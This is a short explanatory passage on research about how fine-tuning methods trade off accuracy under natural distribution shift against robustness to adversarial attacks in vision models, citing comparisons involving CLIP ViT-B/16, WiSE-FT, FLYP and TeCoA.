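A fine-tuning method that helps on natural shifts does not necessarily help against adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li et al.) compared 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on naturally shifted data closely followed in-distribution accuracy, much as it does for models on a fitted line.

They found lower OOD accuracy when training only the head, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that this gave higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on average. Both results are consistent with feature-distortion theory, which predicts that training only the head does better when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

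Li and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness to adversarial attacks. Updating only the network's bias terms, a small share of its parameters, worked best on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, while methods that adapted the attention layers did better on harder ones.

Chopra and colleagues tested the same models for adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift. Under a standard attack, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an ImageNet accuracy of 0%, whether it was zero-shot or fine-tuned with the plain method, WiSE-FT or FLYP. TeCoA, a form of adversarial training, kept 31.2% under attack, but its accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-R images was 57.2%, about 8 points below plain fine-tuning and 18 below WiSE-FT.
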